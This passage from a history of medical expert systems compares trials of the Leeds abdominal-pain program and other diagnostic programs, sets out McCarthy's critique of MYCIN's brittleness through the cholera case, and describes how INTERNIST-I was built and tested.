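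The Leeds group compared the program to a stethoscope, which a clinician can disregard when the sounds do not fit the rest of the case, and did not present it as a replacement for a doctor. They thought all a clinician needed to know about computers was that this one was fallible and gave only probabilities based on the data entered. This was sensible advice about ordinary errors, but it would not help a doctor identify the patients the program could never diagnose correctly.

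### The program in other hospitals

Two large studies of the program's later use seem to contradict each other. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) followed 16,737 patients at eight British centres, 4,075 before the program arrived and 12,662 afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6 percent of cases before and 65.3 percent after. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a program for acute abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, while the clinicians' accuracy stayed at 65 percent. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

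Doctors' accuracy rose from 45.6 to 65.3 percent after a package of measures was introduced in their hospitals, whereas Sutton's 48 to 59 percent is the accuracy of the program by itself. Doctors can improve while using a program that is less accurate than they are, especially if other parts of the package account for much of the improvement.

At four of the centres, Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of structured forms, computer use and performance feedback by dividing 112 doctors into four groups. All of them filled in a form listing the findings to look for. With the form alone, initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 percent. It reached 64.8 percent where doctors were also encouraged to use a computer. Where they received reports on their own performance as well, every hospital averaged 68 percent or more. Doctors with only the form therefore achieved more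 than half of the 19-point gain seen with the form and computer together. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on the Leeds work, Hasman thinks the form probably helped because it led doctors to record more of the relevant findings.

Some of the improvement also came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often, because the study counted a missing diagnosis as an error. The share of patients for whom the first doctor offered none fell from 14 to 2 percent. Patients also benefited. Among those with appendicitis, the proportion whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent, and surgeons performed far fewer operations that found nothing in need of surgery. The drop in deaths was small enough that it could have been due to chance. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in a hospital, although the staggered introduction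 at four of the centres gave some protection against this.

Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) accepted that patients had done better after the system was introduced, but credited much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback. It recommended that future work focus on those two and leave out the computer. It also criticized the program for lacking "common sense" and earlier studies for poor design, bias and selective reporting.

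Some of the disagreement remains even when the studies use the same measure. Adams and colleagues found that the program itself was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2 percent. That is well above Sutton's range, and including the patients whom doctors had thought too obvious to enter would have raised it above 70 percent. Neither study fully explains the gap. Hasman gives two general reasons why such a program can lose accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. Hospitals receive different mixes of patients, which changes the priors, and doctors in different places may mean different things by the same term, which changes the likelihoods. Hasman warns that using the system under those conditions could even become dangerous.

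The program's accuracy was more than 23 points lower than in the first Leeds trial. Adams and colleagues found the drop understandable because registrars took part in the original study and more junior doctors took part in theirs. Only eight patients in the Leeds trial, or 2.6 percent, had diseases outside the program's list. Unless such diseases were many times more common in the later study's hospitals, the program must have made most of its new errors by confusing listed diseases with one another. The fixed list guarantees some errors, but it was probably not the main source of them in these hospitals.

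According to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), seven health districts in the north-west of England began trials of the program in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after a year. Each case took about five minutes on a desktop computer, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

### Programs for indigestion and bleeding

The real programs closest to the invented one dealt with dyspepsia, a broad term for indigestion and similar complaints. One also came from the Leeds group. *Transfer of computer-aided diagnosis of dyspepsia from one geographical area to another* (Horrocks, Lambert and colleagues, 1976) describes a test of it in Airedale, 25 miles away. The researchers interviewed 165 patients just before an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the gullet, stomach and duodenum through a flexible tube. A small desktop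 computer compared each patient's answers with those of 360 earlier patients from Leeds. It correctly predicted 83 percent of the lesions that the endoscopy found, including 19 of 22 stomach cancers. *Computer-assisted Diagnosis of Dyspepsia* reports a test in Bristol that used the same 360 patients for comparison. The system got 63 of 86 diagnoses right and found 14 of 18 stomach cancers, with three false alarms.

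These are good results for a program that had only the patient's own account, and picking out likely cancers for urgent investigation was useful. But the program could return only diagnoses represented among the 360 Leeds patients. The endoscopy used to check its results at Airedale had a similar limit. Endoscopy can show ulcers and cancers but not a heart attack, so a patient with heart trouble would have counted as having no lesion. The 83 percent excludes such patients because it is a share of the lesions found.

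A group in Glasgow built a broader system called GLADYS, which questioned patients automatically, drew on up to 160 items of information and calculated probabilities for ten diagnoses. *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)* (Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues, 1988) gives its subject as non-acute stomach and bowel symptoms. This stated scope excludes a sudden heart attack, but somebody has to judge that the symptoms are not acute before the patient uses the computer.

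*A database on dyspepsia* (Crean, Holden and colleagues, 1994) describes the information the researchers also collected on 1,540 patients. Duodenal ulcer was the main diagnosis in 26 percent, functional dyspepsia in 22 percent and irritable bowel syndrome in 15 percent. The researchers allowed up to three diagnoses for each patient. This removes the simple formula's assumption that nobody has two of the listed diseases at once, but not its other assumption, that everybody has at least one.

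Even for ulcers, which were on its list, the Glasgow system performed poorly when a Swedish hospital tried it on 467 patients using the British data. Several symptoms that pointed to an ulcer in Britain did not do so in Sweden. The system gave promising results with Swedish data, but this was an easier test because the data came from the same patients.

In *Upper Gastrointestinal Tract Bleeding*, Ohmann, Thon and colleagues (1986) studied whether a program in Marburg, West Germany, could identify the source of bleeding from a patient's history and physical examination. The program had categories for gastric ulcer, duodenal ulcer and varices (swollen veins in the gullet), and a fourth for all other sources. They took its frequencies from 362 patients and tested it on the next 95.

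The program was right for 57 of the 95 patients, or 60 percent, and experienced clinicians were right for 55 of 90, or 61 percent. It recognised bleeding varices fairly well but could hardly tell gastric ulcers from duodenal ones. Even by the generous test of giving the wrong type of ulcer a probability below 10 percent, it succeeded for only 7 of the 21 patients with gastric ulcers and 7 of the 19 with duodenal ulcers. The "other" category held 31 of the 95 patients, and the program placed 65 percent of them correctly, more than the clinicians did. Without that category, it would have given a wrong answer for a third of the patients.

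The study also compared the program's probabilities with its accuracy. On average, the program gave its first choice a probability of 73 percent, but that choice was right only 60 percent of the time. In 35 cases it gave one category a probability above 80 percent, and 11 of those answers were wrong. Ohmann and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence may come from treating related findings as separate evidence. They also warn that such probabilities can make clinicians falsely certain. Every patient in the study fitted one of the categories by definition, so a program can be overconfident even without out-of-scope cases.

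The program and the clinicians were almost equally accurate, but they often misdiagnosed different patients. Of the 90 patients whom both assessed, both were right about 40, only the clinician was right about 15, and only the program was right about 16. Someone who always knew which to believe, as nobody does, could have been right about 71 patients, or 79 percent. One way a program can still help equally accurate doctors is by giving them a reason to look again when it disagrees with them.

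How well an "other" category works depends on the past patients in it. Suppose the builders of the invented ulcer program give "other" a prior of 0.05 and scale down the remaining priors. If a fifth of the past patients in that category had heart attacks, and the man's findings are very rare among the rest, the likelihood for "other" is about 0.04. The program then gives "other" a probability of about 75 percent, which is a useful warning, though not a diagnosis. If the category contained no heart attacks, and its likelihood is only 0.0001 because the man's findings are so rare among its patients, "other" gets less than 1 percent and duodenal ulcer returns to 84 percent.

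Mixing several diseases in one "other" category also makes the independence assumption more harmful. Suppose heart attacks make up a fifth of the category, and two findings each occur in 90 percent of the heart attacks and 1 percent of the other patients in the category. About 16 percent of the category then has both findings. But the program stores only the rate of each finding across the category, which is 18.8 percent. It multiplies the two rates, gets 3.5 percent, and so underestimates how well "other" fits a patient with a heart attack.

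### Why a longer list did worse

Hasman reports that the Leeds program performed worse after the group tried to broaden it to include gynaecological disorders, dyspepsia and other conditions. Adding a missing disease, as the invented example did with heart attack, therefore does not always improve a program. Hasman does not give a cause for the decline, but the arithmetic of the first trial may explain it.

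In that trial, adding every missing disease could have gained at most eight correct answers. Each new disease would also have been a possible wrong diagnosis for the 279 patients whom the program already classified correctly. Ovarian cysts and appendicitis can both cause pain low in the abdomen, so adding cysts would lower the probability the program assigned to appendicitis in many women who had it. If the additions had caused the program to misdiagnose more than eight of the 279, overall accuracy would have fallen even if it had diagnosed every unlisted patient correctly. The invented heart attack was easy to add because its findings were a hundred times as likely as in any other disease on the list, and few real additions would be so distinctive.

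Symptom frequencies are also hard to estimate for rare diseases. Only four of the trial's 304 patients had diverticular disease, so a database of 600 patients with the same mix would contain about eight such cases. If half of all people with the disease have a certain symptom, an estimate from eight patients could easily be near a third or two-thirds, and the program multiplies many such estimates together. Most of the unlisted conditions at Leeds were even rarer.

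Adding a disease to the program called for another survey of real patients, because doctors' estimates were a poor substitute for patient data. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (1972), Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues ran the program on 472 patients, once with data from 600 real patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. According to Hasman, the program was significantly less accurate with the estimates.

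More sophisticated mathematics seems to have helped little. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* compared several methods on 1,270 women with abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, one of the areas into which the Leeds group had tried to expand. Allowing for links between symptoms did not significantly improve on the simple formula. The CLRC, a machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London, got a similar result with data on 6,387 Edinburgh patients, covering 33 symptoms and nine diseases. The simple formula was right 74 percent of the time, close to the consultants' 76 percent, while two more elaborate methods were right 65 and 64 percent of the time. These results suggest that accuracy was limited by how much the recorded symptoms could reveal about the diseases.

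A longer list of diseases may be better for patients even if it lowers the program's overall accuracy, because that score counts all mistakes equally. Missing a ruptured spleen can kill someone, while mistaking non-specific pain for gallbladder trouble may lead only to more tests. A hospital might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy to catch a few more emergencies.

According to Hasman, de Dombal concluded from the attempt to expand that such systems should keep to a single area of medicine and, where possible, a single clinical problem. A clinician then has to decide whether each patient's case falls within that problem before entering the data. To exclude the man with the heart attack, the doctor would have to suspect a heart problem before consulting the program.

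## The knowledge that expert systems lacked

A doctor who suspects a heart attack in a man with stomach pain uses knowledge that the ulcer program in the previous section lacked. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, tried to describe this missing knowledge. His lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) used MYCIN as its main example and called expert systems "brittle". Other researchers agreed that something was missing, but thought it was a deeper model of disease, or skills that nobody can write down as rules.

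### What McCarthy meant by brittle

McCarthy used "brittle" to describe programs that are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that usually don't recognise their own limitations. A program can have one fault without the other. XCON's builders extended it for years, but it still had no way to detect when an order was beyond its scope.

McCarthy starts with a program's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for, which in effect is what the program can have information about. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program recorded a patient's age and test results, so Buchanan could list patients among its types of object, but it had no variable that could stand for different patients. MYCIN therefore never compared two patients' infections,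 and McCarthy thought it would be difficult to modify the program to learn from experience.

In an early draft, *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, McCarthy (1982) imagines two members of one family with identical symptoms. One dies after the recommended treatment, and the doctor wants to know what to do for the other. The doctor could not ask MYCIN this question. He or she could only enter the second patient's symptoms as a new case, and the same rules would produce the advice that had just failed.

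Some extensions were therefore much harder than others. Adding an antibiotic meant entering its name and writing some rules about when to use it, which was slow but fitted the existing design. Adding the concept of death would have required representing time, how patients change over time, and some reason to prefer one outcome to another.

### Cholera and the unfamiliar bacterium

McCarthy used cholera as an example to show that MYCIN did not detect when a case was outside its scope. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. Cholera kills through loss of water and salts, sometimes within hours, and the main treatment is to replace them. MYCIN's builders had designed it for blood infections and meningitis,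 not intestinal infections, but its vocabulary included the cholera organism and it still recommended a treatment.

McCarthy reports that when a user entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, the program returned "unrecognized response". It had no entry for *Legionella*, for example, because scientists identified the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished.

When this message appears, the user can see that something has gone wrong. In the cholera case, MYCIN accepted every fact and could recommend antibiotics, but it had no way to represent the danger to the patient's life. This failure was silent because the result looked like any other recommendation.

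The error message was also a weaker safeguard than it seems. It meant only that a word was not on a list, and a misspelling would presumably have produced it too. A user who got the message could enter "unknown" instead, and MYCIN would continue with the other facts it had. If a patient had Legionnaires' disease but no laboratory result yet, the doctor would have no name to type and would never see the message.

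McCarthy did not print a transcript of either exchange, but he was probably describing real sessions. He had the details of a guest account on MYCIN. A note in the 1982 draft warns that its account of the program came from memory and needed checking. That draft mentions neither cholera nor the error message, but both appear in McCarthy's 1983 draft, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*.

### Common sense

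McCarthy thought the most important kind of common-sense knowledge is about how events, including one's own actions, change situations over time. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of his 1984 paper, points out that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do. The doctors who supplied its rules had thought about the effects, but the program contained only their conclusions. A user could not ask what would happen if a patient took penicillin, or when the patient might be ready to go home.

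Treating cholera also requires reasoning about two processes at once, because the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. The AI systems McCarthy knew of represented an event by describing the situation that resulted from it. Such a system could record that the bacteria are dead after tetracycline treatment, but it would skip the days before that, when the patient dies from fluid loss. McCarthy wrote that AI still lacked a convenient way to express knowledge about concurrent events, and he called this a major unsolved problem.

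He also doubted that if-then rules were a good way to store common-sense facts. People who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one they have heard, or to explain why there was none. An if-then rule, by contrast, builds a fact into one procedure. The rule "if the patient has severe watery diarrhoea, suspect cholera" helps to identify the disease, but not to predict what will happen to a patient who already has it.

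Common sense involves a kind of reasoning as well as a body of facts. In standard logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The paper's section *Common Sense Reasoning* gives an example of everyday reasoning that doesn't work this way. If you know that McCarthy has a car, you may decide to ask him for a ride, but you drop the idea when you learn that the car is being repaired. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. McCarthy had developed a formal version, circumscription, in which a program assumes that the only exceptions to a general statement are those it has been told about or can infer. With circumscription, a program could conclude that an antibiotic is enough for an ordinary infection, and withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the patient is losing litres of fluid. But it would still need a way to represent the fluid loss and its effect on the patient.

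Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project to build a huge store of general knowledge by hand, gave a similar diagnosis. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that when people's expert knowledge fails to apply, they fall back on more and more general knowledge, reluctantly because it is less powerful. This general knowledge includes facts from encyclopedias, things an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know (such as that an object can't be in two places at once), and knowledge from distant fields that people apply by analogy. For example, a doctor who has run out of ideas might think of the disease as an enemy in a war and try to contain it.

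Lenat then found an ally in Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-founded DENDRAL and done as much as anyone to promote specialist knowledge. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes expert systems as working on a high plateau of competence and falling steeply at its edge. People have such an edge too, but their plateau is much broader and their fall is gentler. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can turn to general electronics, a handbook, or experience with the same company's other products and, if those fail, switch the circuit off and on or hit it. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the need for such broad knowledge in unexpected situations the Breadth Hypothesis. They admitted they had less hard evidence for it than for the value of specialist knowledge, and argued for it mainly from the limits of language-understanding and learning programs.

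Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that researchers already understood deduction, analogy and the other methods of reasoning well enough, so the main obstacle was the programs' lack of knowledge. McCarthy thought instead that conceptual advances had to come first. The cholera case seems to support McCarthy's view, since adding more facts would not help much if the program had no good way to represent two things happening at once.

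Common sense alone would not have been enough to correct MYCIN's advice in this case. It is common sense that a dead patient can't benefit from the second week of a drug, but it is medical knowledge that cholera can kill within hours. Plenty of sensible people who had never studied medicine would have accepted the two-week course. A program with common sense could have identified the need to check whether the patient would live long enough for the treatment to work, but it would have needed medical knowledge to do the check.

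### "Deep" models of disease

Other researchers thought the missing knowledge was an account of how diseases work. Bobrow and colleagues describe "high road" programs, which reason from the principles of a subject, as "deep", and MYCIN and most other expert systems as "shallow". MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs, but it had no model of how a treatment helps to cure a disease.

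A program with a causal model of cholera could work out that the antibiotic tetracycline alone may not save a patient. The bacteria release a toxin, the toxin makes the intestine pour out fluid, and the loss of fluid leads to shock and death. Tetracycline acts on the bacteria but does not replace the fluid already lost. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a man loses half a litre an hour, that a net loss of seven litres would kill him, and that the drug takes 48 hours to stop the diarrhoea. With the drug alone, he would die after 14 hours. The program could also work out that replacing half a litre an hour would keep him alive until the drug took effect.

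The model needs detail about the mechanisms that matter in the case at hand. A detailed account of how tetracycline stops bacteria from making proteins would go far deeper than anything in MYCIN, but it would not help here because the danger is in the patient's circulation. Someone has to decide which mechanisms to include, and a model of infection and dehydration would still not cover a heart attack.

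The advocates of depth also did not agree on what it meant. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, found no generally accepted answer to the question in their title. They reviewed the weaknesses of first-generation expert systems, including the systems' inability to recognise cases at or beyond the edge of their expertise. They warned that a design aimed at one weakness in isolation was likely to produce a fragile, local solution.

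Keravnou and Washbrook give the example of two programs, one for managing breast cancer and one for lung cancer. A patient whose breast cancer is responding well to radiotherapy also develops lung cancer. The breast cancer program needs to recognise this as soon as possible so that the other program can take part. To do so, it would need what they call "peripheral knowledge", which lets a program recognise problems at the edge of its area or outside it. Their table of causes lists the lack of this knowledge separately from the lack of theories about the subject. A program could have an excellent causal model of breast cancer and still treat signs of lung cancer as an unusual feature of breast cancer.

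MYCIN would have needed very little peripheral knowledge to make its silent failure on cholera visible. A note that intestinal infections may kill by dehydration, and that the doctor should look elsewhere for how to treat the dehydration, would have been enough. MYCIN would have needed a causal model of toxins and circulation only to work out the danger from first principles, without a written warning.

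Keravnou and Washbrook also consider a single system that covers all the closely related areas, so that no case falls at the edge of its knowledge. They find this more appealing when the areas form a cluster than when they form a chain. Medicine has many chains. For example, a program for stomach complaints needs some cardiology because heart attacks can cause stomach pain, and adding cardiology soon requires adding knowledge about the lungs.

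### Skills and practices that rules leave out

More radical critics thought that neither common-sense facts nor causal models would be enough. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules but experts mostly don't. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without working anything out. The Dreyfuses thought that when a developer asks experts for their rules, the experts go back to the kind that beginners use, and a program built on these will be competent at best.

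On this account, a doctor experienced with cholera sees a patient with sunken eyes who is passing litres of fluid, and starts a drip before anyone has identified the organism. MYCIN worked from typed answers and could not see how ill the patient looked. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that a robot physician would have to draw conclusions from a patient's appearance and that computer vision was not ready for this.

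In tests, MYCIN's advice was as good as that of specialists, which counts against the Dreyfuses' view. But McCarthy says the specialists were asked to perform in the same way as the program. If the Dreyfuses were right, that condition excluded much of the specialists' expertise.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that programmers have to decide in advance which objects, properties and relations a program will deal with, and that the program cannot take anything else into account. In one of their examples, someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and gets the answer "yes, in the cells of the eggplant". That is true, but useless to a thirsty person. MYCIN's cholera advice is wrong in much the same way. Tetracycline is a reasonable answer if the question is what will kill the bacteria, but the doctor wants to know what to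 do for the patient.

This is close to McCarthy's point about ontology, but McCarthy wanted richer ontologies. Winograd and Flores thought that any fixed description of a situation would leave something out, so a richer one would have blind spots of its own.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Artificial Experts* (1990), argued that knowledge belongs to communities, and that machines seem to have it because the people around them fill in what is missing. A calculator may convert someone's height to hundredths of a centimetre, and the user rounds it without thinking about it. Hospital staff used to cholera might read "tetracycline" as advice about the infection alone and keep giving fluids. The patient would recover, and everyone might credit the program with good advice.

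Cholera is weak evidence, though, that rules *cannot* capture the missing knowledge. "Replace lost fluids" is ordinary textbook advice, and a programmer could easily have made it a rule. These critics are more convincing when they explain why nobody did. Experts asked how they choose antibiotics may never mention fluids, because they take fluid replacement for granted.

McCarthy and Hubert Dreyfus were on the same panel at the 1983 symposium. Dreyfus had apparently said that human-level AI would take 300 years. McCarthy, whose own estimate was 5 to 500 years, answered that the delay would come from the conceptual advances still needed, not from typing in data. Another exchange was about a reservation program that could not tell whether 6:25 would do as "a little earlier" than 6:30. McCarthy replied that even a robot customer would raise this problem, because the answer depends on the circumstances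 and not on the customer being human. Today's language models handle such requests easily, and they learned to do so mostly from text, without hand-written rules. This is evidence against the 300-year estimate, but it doesn't show that the Dreyfuses were wrong about rules.

### Patches, and programs that need no common sense

Even if one extra rule would have fixed MYCIN's cholera case, developers who rely on such patches have to keep adding them. Lenat's lecture *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* gives the example of a typical diagnostic rule, under which a patient has a problem if the doctor asks about it and the patient says yes. The rule fails when the doctor asks about insanity in the family and the patient lies. The developer then adds a condition to exclude anything a patient might lie about, and later has to add others.

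The extra conditions come from general facts about conversation and have little to do with medicine. For instance, the person answering must understand the question and be willing to tell the truth. Lenat described an attempt to store such facts once and have a program work out how the rule could fail. In a small example, the program produced about half a dozen possible reasons, including that the patient had lied and that the doctor had not understood the answer. A patch can deal only with a failure that someone has noticed or foreseen. General knowledge might help with the rest, and those are the cases in which a silent failure does the most harm.

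McCarthy did not think that every program needed common sense. When a questioner at the lecture compared calling for it to wishing one could fly, McCarthy replied that the need for it was not a truism, since many useful programs, including MYCIN and chess programs, did without it. MYCIN could ignore prognosis because its domain was so narrow. If an antibiotic worked only in patients without a fever, the program would have had to plan how to lower the fever first, but McCarthy knew of no such case and admitted that he was not an expert on bacterial diseases.

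Specialists disagreed about how much the gap mattered. McCarthy asked several whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes for their microcomputers. Some had no objection as long as someone kept it up to date with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others said it was far from usable outside experiments, because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots. He expected a physician to know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea, and was unsure whether MYCIN also needed common sense.

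### The car with measles

One illustration of brittleness is a program that diagnoses a rusty car with measles. The story goes back at least to 1987, when Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a skin-disease program "might decide" an old car had measles because its bodywork had reddish spots. They did not name the program or report a test, and "might" suggests that they made up the example.

Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha later told a fuller version, in which the patient is a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks about spots, learns that they are reddish-brown, asks whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere, and diagnoses measles. It is safest to treat this exchange as an illustration, even though it reads like a transcript. The program is still unnamed, and the pun on "trunk" seems a little too convenient for a real exchange.

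Similar jokes were already going around. Randall Davis's remark about MYCIN and the flat tyre appeared in Time in 1985, and in Lenat's lecture MYCIN diagnoses a broken bicycle with a particular kind of meningitis. These jokes describe the rules accurately, since the rules contained nothing to distinguish a patient from a vehicle, but people don't use medical systems to diagnose vehicles.

Lenat and Guha's other example is more like a mistake that could happen in an office. A program approves a car loan for an applicant listed as 18 years old with twenty years in the same job. One of the numbers is probably a typing error, and any loan officer who looked at both would notice the problem. The program misses it because it has no rule that compares them.

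## Whether broader programs closed the gap

If expert systems fail because their scope is narrow, programs with a wider scope should fail less often. The Leeds program became less accurate when its builders lengthened its list, but they had designed it for a single complaint. A team at the University of Pittsburgh aimed from the start to cover all of internal medicine. Lenat's Cyc project went further and tried to record common sense. Today's language models are broader than either and answer questions in almost every field.

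### INTERNIST-I

The Pittsburgh program, INTERNIST-I, began with Jack Myers, a physician whom other leading doctors consulted about their hardest cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls concluding that internal medicine had become too large for any one person to know. Busy doctors also missed diseases they knew about, because an unusual diagnosis did not occur to them. Myers hoped a computer could help with both problems.

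Myers explained his reasoning on dozens of published cases to Harry Pople, a computer scientist, who tried to program it. Their first version included anatomy and the mechanisms of disease, but it was slow and kept getting stuck in loops. According to Miller's *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), its running time also grew exponentially with the number of findings, and it could not settle on an answer for a patient with two unrelated diseases. To cover more diseases, Myers and Pople replaced it with a simpler program that reasoned in less depth, comparing the patient with a list of findings for each disease.

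By 1982, INTERNIST-1's knowledge base contained more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and had taken 15 person-years to build. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) estimated that it covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. To add a disease, a contributor spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 journal articles. This was slow, but it let the team keep up with new discoveries. They wrote a profile of Legionnaires' disease, for which MYCIN had no entry, and Myers revised it in 1980 after larger studies appeared.

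Each finding on a disease's profile had two numbers. Its evoking strength was how strongly the finding suggested that disease, and its frequency was how often patients with the disease had it. A third number, import, belonged to the finding itself and was how badly it needed an explanation in any patient. The program converted these numbers into points:

| Number | Finding present and on the profile (evoking strength) | Finding on the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not on the profile (import) |
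|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, jaundice, and clumps of protein called Mallory bodies in a liver biopsy. These have evoking strengths of 2, 1 and 3 on the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, so the disease gets 10 + 4 + 20 = 34 points. Most people with the disease have a fever (frequency 4), but this patient doesn't, so it loses 15. The patient also has a finding of import 3 that is not on the profile, which subtracts another 10 and leaves a total of 9.

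The program then had to work out which diseases were rivals and which might be present together. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them alone. Two liver diseases were usually rivals, while a liver disease and a brain disease could both be present. The program accepted the leading diagnosis if it had no rivals or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. It then set aside the findings that this diagnosis explained and repeated the process on the rest. Myers remembers one case in which it correctly made eleven diagnoses.

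If no disease was far enough ahead, the program asked more questions. When it had no useful ones left, it printed the candidates in order with a note that it could not decide between them. This was a limited form of abstention. The Leeds program had no equivalent for patients whose disease was not on its list.

But Miller and colleagues point out that a disease's lead over its competitors mattered, not its absolute score. The patient with 9 points would receive a firm diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis if no other disease explained the same findings. The invented ulcer program hid a poor fit by dividing by the total, and INTERNIST-I could hide one by comparing diseases only with one another. A list of 500 diseases makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but when it is missing, the program can still give a firm diagnosis of the wrong disease.

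### The 1982 test

Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an expert discussant reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The program received only the findings available to the discussant. The researchers compared its diagnoses with those of the discussants and of the clinicians who had treated the patients.

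The researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept 19. In the other 23, at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base, so the program could not have got the whole case right. The researchers had expected to lose about this many. If a case has three major diagnoses and the knowledge base contains 75 percent of all diagnoses, the chance that it contains all three is 0.75³, or 42 percent. To cover all three in 95 percent of such cases, the knowledge base would need to contain more than 98 percent of all diagnoses. The last few percent therefore matter a great deal for patients with several diseases, who are often the ones a doctor most wants help with.

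The 19 remaining cases had 43 major diagnoses between them:

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated tentatively | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58 percent), compared with 28 (65 percent) for the clinicians and 35 (81 percent) for the discussants. It also named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. The three-diagnosis gap between the program and the clinicians is small for a sample of this size, and the cases were hard. The result was remarkable for a system of simple scores that its makers called ad hoc.

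The clinicians, though, were not limited to a fixed list of diseases. If INTERNIST-I had done equally well on every disease in its knowledge base, and the knowledge base had covered 75 percent of the diagnoses in an unselected series, the program would have found about 44 percent of them. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use and should remain a research tool.

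### More diseases, but the same missing facts

By design, every major diagnosis in the 19 cases was in the knowledge base, so missing diseases cannot explain the 18 diagnoses that the program failed to make. Some mistakes came from omissions or wrong numbers in the profiles, which the team could correct one by one, but others came from limits on the kinds of fact the program could represent.

INTERNIST-I had no way to represent the order of events. Miller gives the example of a patient with appendicitis whose pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by a fever. Another patient, with Crohn's disease, has long had lower-right pain and a fever, and then develops pain around the navel. The program would have received the same list of findings for both, except that one abdominal pain was "acute" and the other "chronic".

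The program also had trouble with anatomy. In one test case, it could not determine whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.

The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low potassium and a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on this disturbance, so a doctor would want to know what had lowered the potassium. The program's profile of the disturbance mixed causes with effects, so the program treated the low potassium as explained and never looked for another cause. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had accepted one.

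McCarthy described the same kind of failures in MYCIN. INTERNIST-I made the right disease much less likely to be missing from the list, but it did much less to solve the problem of facts the program could not represent.

Restoring the missing depth was difficult in such a large field. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, imagine a patient with one disease that raises the level of a substance in the blood and another that lowers it. The level may be normal, but it would be odd to list a normal level as a sign of either disease. Writing a separate profile for every combination of diseases is impractical, since 500 diseases make 124,750 pairs. A program that modeled the mechanisms could calculate the combined effect.

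ABEL, a program for disorders of the blood's acidity and salts, did reason this way, using five levels of detail. It started at the simplest level and moved to a deeper one when its explanation did not match the data. Szolovits and Pauker report that almost any unexpected finding sent it straight to the deepest level. This was tolerable in ABEL's small field, but a program for all of medicine would have spent enormous effort on any patient who differed from the textbook. They ask how a program can recognise when an apparently simple case is complex without treating every case as complex.

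Rule-based programs like MYCIN were hard to expand for a different reason. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, explain that whoever writes the rules has to anticipate how each one will interact with all the others. As a program covers a wider subject, new rules often interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to predict and repair. They wrote that few programs, if any, were actively advising doctors at the time.

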